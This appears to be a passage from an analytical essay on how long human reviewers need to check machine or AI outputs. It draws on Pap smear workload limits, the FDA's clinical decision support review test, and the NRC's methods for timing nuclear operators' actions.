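A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb on a glass slide. A technologist searches the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or could become so. The 1990 Los Angeles Times article *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* described the job as staring at hundreds of thousands of cells to find a handful that matter. Most slides are normal. Technologists at an Indianapolis laboratory, discussed below, found something abnormal on about one in ten.

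A supervisor must confirm any abnormal cells the technologist reports, but usually nobody else looks at a slide reported as normal before the patient gets the result. Calling a slide normal is therefore much like approving a system's proposal. It is the quickest answer and usually correct, and a mistake may stay hidden until the woman's next smear or until she has cancer.

### "Pap mills" and the law of 1988

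In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal published "Lax Laboratories", an article on cancers that Pap tests missed because of laboratory errors. The Virginia General Assembly's *Clinical Laboratory Testing* (1989) describes the national controversy that followed. At a Senate hearing in January 1988, witnesses said that as many as 20% to 40% of results were inaccurate. They blamed unregulated laboratories and "pap mills", which processed thousands of tests a day with almost no quality control, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Senator Barbara Mikulski, a chief sponsor of the bill that became law that year, complained of "overworked, undersupervised technicians".

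The evidence of high error rates was weaker than the publicity implied. Heritage Foundation's *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs* calls the newspaper articles naive and sometimes sensational, and a range as wide as 20% to 40% suggests that nobody had measured the error rate well. Experts also disagreed about individual slides. When a large Californian laboratory was about to lose federal payments in 1989, its spokesman said an independent laboratory had read the same 45 cases as the government's reviewers and reached different results (Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests*).

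Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), one person may review at most 100 slides a day. The limit was based on expert consensus, according to Gutierrez (2016) in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Regulators set it without a study showing that people could safely read 100 slides but not 120.

### One hundred slides in no less than eight hours

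The current rule is section 493.1274 of Title 42 of the federal regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. Its main requirements are:

- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in any 24-hour period, counting every laboratory where they work.
- They must take at least an eight-hour workday to examine 100 slides.
- A supervisor must set a personal limit for each technologist, based on that person's performance, and reassess it at least every six months.
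- A second qualified person must review at least 10% of the cases that technologists have called negative, before the laboratory reports those results.
- The laboratory must record how many slides each person examined in each 24-hour period and how many hours they spent on them.

For anyone who spends less than eight hours examining slides, the limit shrinks in proportion:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

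A four-hour shift therefore allows 4 × 100 ÷ 8 = 50 slides. The same limit applies to a full-time employee who spends four hours at the microscope and four on other duties. A ten-hour shift still allows only 100 slides, the absolute maximum.

At 100 slides in eight hours, the technologist has an average of 4.8 minutes (288 seconds) per slide. That is more than twice the benefits officer's 126 seconds, but it includes handling the slide, recording the result and taking breaks. Unlike a minimum time per slide, the cap lets a technologist finish an easy slide in two minutes and spend ten on a difficult one.

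Each person's limit should often be lower than 100 slides. The federal agency that oversees the laboratories tells its inspectors that not everyone can examine 100 slides accurately, and that a laboratory does not satisfy the rule by setting the same limit for everyone (CMS, 2025).

Other authorities have chosen different figures. A Wadsworth Center document (2026) on proposed revisions to New York State's standards has a limit of 80 gynaecological slides. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists 32 slides a day for Britain and 25 to 50 for Italy. These authorities may count slides differently, but the differences between their figures are too large to suggest that 100 is a natural limit of human attention.

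### When a machine chooses where to look

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the technologist to examine. A competing system, FocalPoint, selects ten. The selection leaves out most of the cells, so the technologist sees more information per area examined. If every field looks normal, the technologist may report the slide as negative without looking at the rest of it. If any field looks abnormal, they must review the whole slide.

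The FDA first allowed 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. These figures came from trials in which most technologists screened for much less than eight hours. The pathologist Tarik Elsheikh chaired an American Society of Cytopathology task force on the subject. In *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, Elsheikh (2012) points out that the highest daily average in the ThinPrep trial, 230 slides, came from someone who screened for 4.2 hours a day. The manufacturer had scaled the number up to eight hours without allowing for fatigue.

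Laboratories also counted machine-assisted slides in different ways. In 2010 FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* introduced a common method:

| What the technologist examines | Counts as | Average time at the legal maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fields the machine selected | 0.5 slides | 2.4 minutes |
| The whole slide, without the fields | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| The fields and then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

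The total may not exceed 100. If a share *f* of machine-assisted slides goes on to full review, each slide counts on average as 0.5 × (1 − *f*) + 1.5 × *f*, or 0.5 + *f*, so the technologist may examine up to 100 ÷ (0.5 + *f*) slides. That is 200 slides if none need full review, 142 if 20% do, and 100 if half do.

The method sensibly allows more time for difficult slides. But checking the whole slide triples its count, from 0.5 to 1.5, so a technologist trying to get through a large pile has a reason to decide that a doubtful cell is normal.

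Even the half-slide allowance can leave little time to examine each slide. At 200 slides a day, each slide gets 144 seconds. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide and using the laboratory's computer system take 91 seconds. That leaves 53 seconds to examine 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

### AI-assisted digital screening

With the latest systems, technologists review slides on a screen instead of through a microscope. A slide may hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells. Hologic's Genius system, which the FDA authorised in 2024, photographs the whole slide and uses an AI algorithm to pick out the cells most likely to matter for the diagnosis. The technologist sees a gallery of 30 images, and can also call up 30 more and browse the image of the whole slide. The instructions require the technologist to review the whole gallery, and to examine the glass slide if the diagnosis is uncertain.

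FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* applies the same counting method. A case reviewed with the AI counts as half a slide, and a case that also needs a full review of the glass slide counts as one and a half. A technologist can therefore review up to 200 AI-assisted cases in an eight-hour day, but the supervisor must still set an individual limit for each technologist. CMS accepts a higher number for a device only if the manufacturer's product insert states it. The manufacturer's instructions thus become part of the workload rule, as a provider's instructions could under the EU AI Act.

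In the trial, the AI made review more sensitive overall. When reviewers read slides that an expert panel had judged abnormal, they called them normal 8.3% of the time with the AI and 9.9% of the time when they examined the glass by hand. For cancers alone, they made four such mistakes in 96 readings with the AI and one without it, too few to show a difference. Reviewers using the AI also raised more false alarms, reporting precancerous changes or cancer in 3.3% of readings of normal slides, compared with 1.8% by hand.

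The FDA also looked for a link between review time and accuracy and found almost none. The 12 technologists in the timing study had median review times of 46 to 148 seconds per case. The fastest caught 92.3% of abnormal cases, while one with a median of 116 seconds caught 81.3%.

This doesn't mean that an employer could halve everyone's review time without harm, because the comparison is between different people working at speeds that suited them, and the faster readers may have been better at the job. More than 30% of the cases were abnormal, about three times the share in the Indianapolis laboratory, so the technologists had more reason than usual to stay alert. To find out what hurrying does, researchers have to observe the same people at different speeds.

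### What happened when technologists sped up

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Indianapolis laboratory tested faster screening with three technologists who used the ThinPrep machine and had between 2.5 and 18.5 years of experience. The laboratory asked them to work at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three, and finally about 15% faster still for two weeks. They screened 9,667 smears, and colleagues outside the study screened every one again. A second study, by Levi and colleagues, used the same design with three technologists and the FocalPoint machine. Elsheikh's 2012 presentation gives its results.

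| | ThinPrep, usual speed | ThinPrep, fastest phase | FocalPoint, usual speed | FocalPoint, fastest phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides reported abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Share of abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% | 1% | 6.9% |

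In both studies the technologists saved time partly by doing fewer full reviews, and they missed more. The ThinPrep miss rates are based on only 11 and 21 missed slides, so the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08). For the fastest ThinPrep phase, the published results for individual technologists add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 8.6%, not the published 8.3%. A fall from 10.4% to 8.6% would still be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p is about 0.02).

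Only six people took part. All of them worked through the phases in the same order, so growing fatigue may explain part of the result. In the ThinPrep study, the technologists also knew that someone would check every slide, which may have made them less careful. Still, two laboratories with different machines got similar results.

Under the FDA's later counting method, the ThinPrep technologists' usual pace equals about 66 slides a day (87.8 × 0.752), and their fastest about 83 (118.5 × 0.701). The FocalPoint figures are about 67 and 79. Technologists missed more abnormalities at the fastest pace, yet it was still below the legal maximum of 100. A laboratory could have adopted that pace permanently without breaking the daily limit, unless the supervisor had set lower limits for individual technologists.

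### Seventy slides instead of one hundred

In 2011 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended a stricter limit for machine-assisted screening. A laboratory's technologists should average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count, and screen for no more than seven hours in an eight-hour shift, with mandatory breaks. This allows six minutes for each full slide. To discourage skipping, the society also recommends that technologists fully review at least 15% of machine-assisted slides, or twice the share that turn out abnormal, whichever is higher.

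Other professional societies endorsed these recommendations, but they aren't law. Elsheikh (2015) explains that 70 is meant as an average for the laboratory, so an especially capable technologist may do more. If 20% of slides get a full review, 70 slides by the FDA's count equals 100 actual slides.

Research on manual screening also suggests that a slower pace helps. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* (2013) compared three large trials of screening machines. The machines did worse relative to people when the people screened no more than 50 slides a day, worked for less than six hours, and spent at least six minutes on each slide. The trials may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than following the same technologists as they speed up.

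The legal maximum has not changed. Birdsong (2012), presenting for a consortium of professional bodies, asked for a way to revise the limits within a reasonable time when robust new evidence appeared. The FDA nevertheless used the limit of 100 slides again for the Genius system, more than a decade after the studies of hurried technologists.

### Rechecking the negative slides

The review of 10% of negative cases is supposed to show whether a technologist's personal limit is too high. The laboratory picks most of these cases at random but must include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cancer. CMS says the procedure should keep technologists from knowing which slides will be rechecked. Rechecked slides count towards the workload of the technologist who rechecks them, so a laboratory can't add them to a full day's work.

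This check gives limited information about an individual technologist. Suppose a technologist screens 10,000 slides in six months and misses 5% of the 1,000 abnormal ones. They will report 9,050 slides as negative, including 50 misses. A random 10% sample of those would contain about 905 slides, including about five misses. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rescreening finds only 30% of missed abnormalities, so the second reader would probably find one or two.

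A colleague who misses 10% would have about three misses found. Even after six months, the supervisor would have too few misses to tell reliably which of them was better. Including more high-risk patients would help. So would a set of seeded errors, because every slide in it would test whether the technologist can spot an abnormality.

Laboratories have other ways to discover mistakes. When a patient has a serious abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine all her normal smears from the previous five years that it still has. It must also compare serious findings with any tissue examination results it has. A second reader can examine the same slide years after the first, whereas an inspector who reopens a benefits decision may find that the screen the officer saw no longer exists.

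### Which AI approvals could have a cap

A cap works well for smears because each slide takes roughly the same amount of work. Each holds one patient's specimen, prepared and stained in a standard way. Where the work differs, the half-slide and one-and-a-half-slide rules adjust the count. Errors are also well defined, even if experts sometimes disagree about a slide, and laboratories can estimate how many abnormal slides they miss. These conditions allowed researchers to show that 100 may be too high, although they weren't necessary for choosing that number.

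Checking AI readings of mammograms has much the same features, since later scans and biopsies reveal many missed cancers. Comparing an extracted figure with a scanned invoice does too, since a second reviewer can settle most disagreements by looking at the original. A cap might also suit confirming biometric matches, if the authorities later establish who the person was.

Search warrants are less uniform than slides, but a court could adapt the half-slide idea and count a 2,000-word affidavit as two 1,000-word ones. Benefit claims would be harder to weight, because a claim can look simple until the officer notices an unexplained deposit. Actions by AI agents vary even more, so approving a database deletion should use up more of the allowance than approving a web search.

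A cap also does little if approvers don't see the information they need. With a cap of 100 denials a day per doctor, Cigna would have needed about 73 doctors working every weekday, but they would still have seen only the procedure and the diagnosis.

### When the maximum becomes the target

Employers may treat a legal maximum as a normal day's work, so the federal rule states that the limit "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". In 2010 the FDA reported that supervisors were not setting the personal limits the law required, and it repeated that the maximum was not an expectation for daily productivity.

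According to Elsheikh, some laboratories also give technologists productivity "expectations" instead of targets, which the law usually permits because they differ from person to person and don't require a minimum number of slides every day. A technologist whose manager expects 95 slides may still treat that number as a target.

The ThinPrep study shows that it takes little pressure to make reviewers less careful. The researchers told the technologists that the higher numbers were not a quota, but the technologists set themselves quotas anyway, and two used a timer to keep pace. In later interviews, they said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to review the whole slide. They sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They had felt guilty about thinking less about the patients, and didn't believe they could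 work at that speed routinely.

Gutierrez's presentation suggested adjusting how much each type of slide counts for each technologist. The imaging machine would start with weights based on median review times from a study of 102 technologists, then adjust them based on each person's performance over the previous two to four weeks. This could help a careful technologist who takes longer than the standard weights allow. But if the machine measured performance mainly by speed, a technologist who rushed for a month would be allowed to review even more slides. The presentation also suggested keeping each person's weights within a fixed range, which would limit this effect but not remove it.

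Inspectors already have the records to check for a hidden target. If a laboratory's technologists have different personal limits but nearly all finish between 95 and 100 slides every day, the limits probably have little to do with how well each technologist can see.

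## Clinical decision software: a law that says what the doctor must be able to see

Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that recommends diagnoses or treatments does not count as a medical device, provided that the doctor can check the basis for its recommendations.

This matters to software makers because the FDA regulates devices and may require clearance or approval before they go on sale. Congress created the exception in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains that software must meet four conditions to qualify:

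- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
- Its maker intends it to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", and does not intend them to rely primarily on what it recommends.

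The last condition is the review test. Software that analyzes images is still a device even if it passes this test, so the Genius smear system would be a device however well it explained its choice of cells. The health secretary can also bring exempt software back under the device rules, after a period for comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for people's health.

The exception gives makers a commercial reason to explain their software's recommendations. Article 22 of the GDPR gives organisations a similar reason to involve a person, but data protection authorities say much less about what that person's screen should show.

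### What the software should disclose

The FDA published its first final guidance on the exception in September 2022. The text is available in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a consultancy's transcript with a misleading year in its title. To pass the review test, the FDA recommended that makers disclose:

- the software's purpose, including which professionals should use it and for which patients;
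- the inputs, meaning the medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be;
- the logic or methods in plain language, e.g., whether the recommendations come from an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning;
- the data behind the method, so that doctors can judge whether it represents their own patients;
- the results of clinical validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely;
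- relevant facts about the patient in question, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

The FDA wanted this explanation even for complex or proprietary software. The list isn't binding, and makers may use another approach if it lets doctors review the basis for a recommendation.

Only the facts about the individual patient have to appear in the software's output. Everything else can go in the labelling, such as a manual. This division is sensible because the purpose, logic, data and validation results are the same for every patient. A doctor who studies them for an hour and then uses the software for 500 patients has spent about seven seconds per patient on them.

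Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. One product ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, and another ranks depression treatments similarly. The cancer product passes because it provides the full study reports with a short summary of each study's strength, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings from the drugs' labels. The depression product fails because it omits the full reports, the best matches, and the warnings.

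Identifying the best matches gives the doctor much more useful information per word read. If the database held 40 reports of 6,000 words each, a doctor reading 238 words a minute would need almost 17 hours to read them all. Reading only the three best matches would take about 76 minutes, which is still too long for most appointments. Reading a 100-word summary of each of the three would take just over a minute in total.

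### When there is no time to review

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the review test however much its maker discloses, because the doctor "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA added that urgency increases automation bias.

Makers can still sell software for urgent decisions, such as an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But the FDA oversees it as a medical device, because the doctor may be unable to check its reasoning in time.

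The current guidance keeps this rule and illustrates it with pairs of similar products. The FDA slide deck *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) confirms that the urgent product in each pair fails the review test.

| Not time-critical | Time-critical |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicting the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
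| Recommending care for chronic low back pain | Recommending care for acute back pain that may need immediate treatment |
| Estimating the risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | Predicting death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate action |

The FDA has never said how many minutes or hours make a decision time-critical. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a webinar on the first guidance, Mark Sendak of Duke asked for a figure. He suggested that if a doctor needs *x* hours to read the relevant literature, a developer could have the algorithm predict events more than *x* hours ahead. Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the FDA's digital health centre, replied that there was no single cut-off, because the answer depends on the condition, the place of care and other factors.

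Sendak's proposal rightly compares the time a review needs with the time available, but a prediction about the next 24 hours does not give the doctor 24 hours to decide, because the heart attack may come in the first hour and treatment may take time to work. At a town hall in March 2026, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency confirmed that the 24-hour cardiovascular prediction leaves too little time for review. It added that other warnings about harm within 24 hours might leave enough. Use in acute care doesn't automatically make software a device, so developers have to argue each case without a time threshold.

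Some critics objected to the rule itself. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports regulatory attorney Brad Thompson's view that the FDA had no statutory basis for adding time-critical decisions to the definition of a device. Urgency is not among the statute's four conditions. But the statute does require that the doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation, which seems hard to do without time.

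### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January, but the statute did not change. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions and held back new software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that FDA Commissioner Makary wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They consider it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

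| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical software | Counts as directing the doctor, and also fails the review test | Fails the review test |
| A single recommendation or risk score | Counts as directing the doctor | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Explanation of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |
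| Amount of information | No advice on overload | Put the most relevant information first and make further detail available |

The change on time-critical software makes little difference to whether software counts as a device, because failing one condition is enough to make it one. The change answers part of Thompson's objection. An urgent recommendation is still a recommendation, so the FDA's original claim that urgent software directs the doctor was hard to defend. The agency now relies only on the lack of time for review. The 6 January version still contained a trace of the old claim, which the National Law Review described as a possible oversight, and the FDA deleted it in the correction.

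The new policy on single recommendations matters more. In 2022 the FDA reasoned that doctors are more likely to accept a single answer than to consider alternatives, which is a form of automation bias. The revised guidance leaves out this argument and allows, for example, software that recommends one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if no other choice is clinically appropriate.

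The guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether there is only one appropriate option, as the National Law Review points out. If the agency relies on the maker's opinion, the software's mistakes could be hidden from the doctor. For example, software that wrongly rules out one of two antibiotics would present the other as the only choice.

The FDA's advice on information density, a term it doesn't use, is that makers should avoid "information overload" by "prioritizing the most decision-relevant information". The FDA doesn't suggest a maximum length or a way to measure relevance, so makers still decide what to put on the first screen.

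### Two screens for the same dose

Suppose the usual dose of a blood-thinning drug is 5 mg twice a day. Its approved label halves the dose for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having at least 1.5 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood, a sign of poor kidney function. A doctor is choosing a long-term dose for an 81-year-old woman, and the decision isn't urgent.

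Two imaginary products both list 2.5 mg as the first choice and 5 mg as the second, but they explain this differently:

| | Screen that would fail | Screen that would probably pass |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Dosing support" | Helps doctors choose a long-term dose for adults; not for emergencies |
| Inputs | "Patient record" | Age 81, weight 58 kg, creatinine 1.1 mg per decilitre |
| Logic | "Proprietary algorithm" | The label halves the dose if two of the three conditions hold; here, age and weight do |
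| Data | "100,000 patients" | Links to the current label and the trials behind it, with a description of the patients |
| Validation | "Clinically validated" | Agreed with pharmacists in 498 of 500 test cases; describes both errors |
| Missing or doubtful | Nothing shown | The weight is 14 months old |

The first screen has much the same faults as a product in one of the FDA's examples. That product suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its maker discloses that the algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA considers this inadequate because the doctor can't tell which information the software takes from the patient's record, which variables influenced the result most, or whether the training data represents their patients.

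On the second screen, the doctor can see that the weight may be out of date. If the woman now weighs 63 kg, she meets only one condition and should get 5 mg. The lower dose might not protect her well enough against a stroke. If the screen contains 120 words, the doctor can read it in about 30 seconds and then weigh her. To find the same error with the first screen, the doctor would have to look up the label, search the record and work out the dose without help.

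The doctor would also benefit from seeing both doses. Under the 2022 guidance, recommending only 2.5 mg would have made the software a device. Now the FDA might not enforce the device rules, on the grounds that only one dose is appropriate, but whether that is true depends on the woman's current weight, which the software doesn't have.

Whether software is exempt depends on the drug as well as on what the screen shows. The FDA regards software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose as supporting a time-critical decision, so no explanation would make it exempt.

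### Machine-learning models

A doctor can apply the label's three conditions in their head. A neural network might combine 300 items from the patient's record. The maker could list them all, describe the patients in the training data, and report that the network chose the right dose for 92% of patients in a validation study. The doctor could then judge whether the woman resembles the patients in the study, but not whether the network has chosen the wrong dose for her, as it did for 8% of them.

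A screen that named age and weight as the main influences on the recommendation would help. But the doctor still couldn't work out what the network would recommend at 63 kg, and would have to enter that weight and trust the new answer.

The FDA doesn't accept that such models are too complex to review. At the 2022 webinar, O'Leary said that even software based on deep neural networks can qualify for the exception, and pointed to information about how an algorithm was trained and on which populations. O'Leary added that the agency may interpret the test differently if the intended users are specialists. In 2026 the FDA said large language models may also qualify if they sufficiently enable doctors to review the basis for their recommendations.

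These replies show that a maker can satisfy the FDA with a good enough description, but not that doctors who read it catch more of the model's errors.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers have an interest in avoiding blame, and they were commenting on devices, not exempt software. But a doctor who can't evaluate a language model in a device would presumably find it no easier to evaluate one in an exempt product.

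The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper whose framework takes into account how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Such a framework could require more evidence for a dangerous drug than for a mild one, even if the doctor's screen explained both equally well. The Chamber supports the approach but doesn't want it to cover software outside the legal definition of a device. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments on regulating these devices.

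### Disclosures that nobody reads

A longer explanation may also go unread. The maker can put the method, data and validation results in a manual, but a doctor who joins a hospital after it bought the software may never open the manual. Doctors are more likely to read facts on the screen, but they have a lot else to read during an appointment.

The FDA has acknowledged the problem. When a participant in the 2022 webinar asked how much detail would still be practical, O'Leary answered that makers should tailor the information to the intended user, who must be able to understand it. The 2026 guidance goes further with its advice on overload. Experiments can test whether additional information makes reviewers perform worse, but putting the age of the weight measurement above the description of the trials is sensible either way.

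Shortening the explanation is also risky, because the maker might move unfavorable details, such as poor results for patients with kidney disease, to a page that few doctors open. The disclosure would still be available, and the first screen would look clear.

### What doctors can review and what they do review

The review test concerns what the maker intends doctors to be able to do, and doesn't require them to read the explanation before accepting a recommendation. A doctor who accepts 2.5 mg after two seconds on the second screen has reviewed no more than one who does the same on the first, and the software keeps its exemption. Cigna's doctors may well have been able to open patients' files, but former employees said they didn't.

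The FDA also assumes that doctors have enough time for decisions that aren't urgent. In its examples of software that passes, the intended professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the basis for the recommendations. Doctors in a busy clinic may not have that time. If a doctor has ten minutes per patient and the software makes eight recommendations, each with 120 words of explanation, reading the explanations takes four minutes, or 40% of the appointment.

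In the FDA's defence, the test only determines which products the agency regulates as devices, usually before anyone knows which hospitals will buy them. Asked about training, O'Leary pointed out that the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. A hospital can set its own rules on how doctors use the software. But the exception makes the maker responsible for the information without requiring anyone to give doctors time to review it.

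Usability testing could show whether doctors use the explanation. The guidance says some developers may need this testing to find out whether they meet the review test. At the 2026 town hall, the FDA said it had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would be suitable, though it may ask for information about usability tests if it doubts that a product qualifies.

A developer could test this by seeding errors, such as out-of-date patient weights, and counting how many wrong doses doctors accept. The doctors would need to work under the time pressure of an ordinary clinic.

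## Nuclear plant operators: measuring the time a task needs against the time available

The FDA treats some medical decisions as too urgent for review but has no method for working out how much time a review needs. Nuclear regulators have one for operators' tasks, because some accidents leave only minutes to act. Engineers calculate how soon a task must be finished to prevent harm and measure how long a crew takes to do it. A plant may rely on a person to close a valve or pull a fuse only if the person can do it within that limit, with time to spare.

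The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the method in guidance for its own reviewers, in most detail in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007), which deals with fires. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of both safety equipment and its backups. The NRC then required plants to separate the two, for example with a barrier that can withstand fire for three hours. Many plants planned instead to send someone to work the equipment by hand, often without the NRC's approval. The NRC accepted that this could be safe, but needed a way to decide when a person could replace a barrier.

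### Time available and time required

The time available runs from the first cue that someone must act, such as an alarm, to the moment when harm follows if nobody does. The time required has two parts. Diagnosis time covers examining the data and deciding to act. Implementation time covers fetching tools and instructions, walking to the equipment, operating it, and checking that the action worked. An action is acceptable if:

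diagnosis time + implementation time + margin ≤ time available

The NRC distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions. An action is feasible if a crew completes it within the available time in one attempt out of three. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. The time margin is meant to make feasible actions reliable.

### Breaking the task into steps

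The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) starts with the functions a plant must perform to stay safe. Designers assign each function to people or machines and divide it into tasks. They then work out which alarms, displays and controls each task requires, and check that no job involves too much work.

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the agency's standard review plan, explains that even a step like "Start Pump A" has to be divided further before anyone can judge its workload. The operator has to open the right display, find the pump, confirm that it is the right one, check that it is safe to start, open its controls, switch it on, and verify that it is running. The plant estimates a time for each step, including mental steps such as diagnosis.

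The displays must let the operators work out what action is needed, carry it out and see whether it succeeded. A falling water level may show that a valve has closed by mistake, but not which valve. The NRC's fire guidance therefore calls for enough instruments to identify the cause. It also warns that several instruments can fail together if they share a power supply, and that their wrong readings may agree and look normal.

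### Timing the crews

Next, the plant times a crew doing the task. Under the fire guidance, the plant picks the crew at random and may not limit the choice to the most recently trained. The crew works with the smallest number of people allowed on a shift, fetches its tools from their usual places, and wears breathing apparatus if a real fire might require it. No crew member may have another job during the fire, such as fighting it.

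Trials are necessary because people underestimate how long things take. The NRC mentions a complex action that took nearly 90 minutes in a fairly realistic demonstration, though someone had estimated 30. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024), at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, got their times for such actions by interviewing plant operators. The NRC accepts interviews for a first estimate but warns that estimates based on judgment can be biased.

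The 2016 review plan is stricter than the fire guidance, which requires only one crew to demonstrate an action. At an existing plant, every crew must perform the action on a realistic simulator. The crews' average time must not exceed the earlier estimate, and each crew's own time plus the margin must be less than the time available. The NRC also recommends that the people who first check an estimate not be the ones who made it.

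### How much margin to add

A demonstration leaves out much of what slows people down in a real fire, such as smoke, a jammed valve wheel or fear. In 2004 the NRC asked six experts how much time to add for this. In one of their examples, a fire threatens to open relief valves and let coolant escape from the reactor, and someone must pull fuses to prevent it:

| Step | Time in the demonstration |
|---|---|
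| Detect and locate the fire | 5 minutes |
| Choose and instruct an operator | 1 minute |
| Walk to the cabinet | 1 minute |
| Find and pull the fuses | 1 minute |
| Report back | 1 minute |
| Total | 9 minutes |

The crew had about 20 minutes to complete the action. The six experts first wanted to add between 1 and 30 minutes to the original time of 9 minutes. After discussing their reasons, they wanted to add between 9 and 18, and most were close to doubling the original time to 18 minutes, which would leave the crew enough time. But two experts had revised totals of 21 and 27 minutes, which are longer than the crew had.

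After working through more examples, the panel recommended that the time available be at least twice the demonstrated time. The panel relied on expert opinion because a search had found no suitable data. The NRC abandoned the regulation it had convened the panel for, and it stresses in its guidance that doubling is not mandatory.

Under the 2016 review plan, the NRC accepts the margin between the time required and the time available if it equals the longest time it would take to recover from any single credible mistake. If the margin is less than 30 minutes, the NRC looks at the case more closely and expects the plant to have checked its estimate in at least two ways.

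If the crew can't finish in time, the plant can change the task, for example by storing tools where people will use them or assigning more staff. If that fails, the review plan says "automation should be considered". The fire guidance suggests going back to fire barriers, with detectors and automatic sprinklers where appropriate.

### Fixed minimum times

An industry standard offers a simpler test for early design work, before there is a crew to time. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, set minimum response times that designers had to assume. If the plant couldn't wait that long, designers had to automate the action or redesign the system. The later edition, *ANS 58.8* (1994), has one table of minimum diagnosis times for different plant conditions and another for the time operators need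 to act. For a pressurised-water reactor, the standard can give a minimum of 7 minutes before an operator starts a single action after a fairly common event, 14 minutes after an infrequent one, and 26 minutes after the most severe kind.

The NRC found the standard's data too broad, and probably too cautious, for most of the fire actions it was considering. The 2016 review plan says the times were validated on analogue controls and may not be accurate for digital ones. A measured time can therefore become outdated when the controls change. The standard's current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times.

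Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a single figure of about 30 minutes. Under its *Early initiation of safety systems*, a plant's safety systems should keep it within safe limits for that long without relying on an operator, although inspectors can also consider operator actions within that period.

These minimums apply to the plant's design. Unlike a minimum review time, they don't invalidate a quick decision, so an operator who correctly closes a valve after two minutes breaks no rule.

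### A benefits claim, step by step

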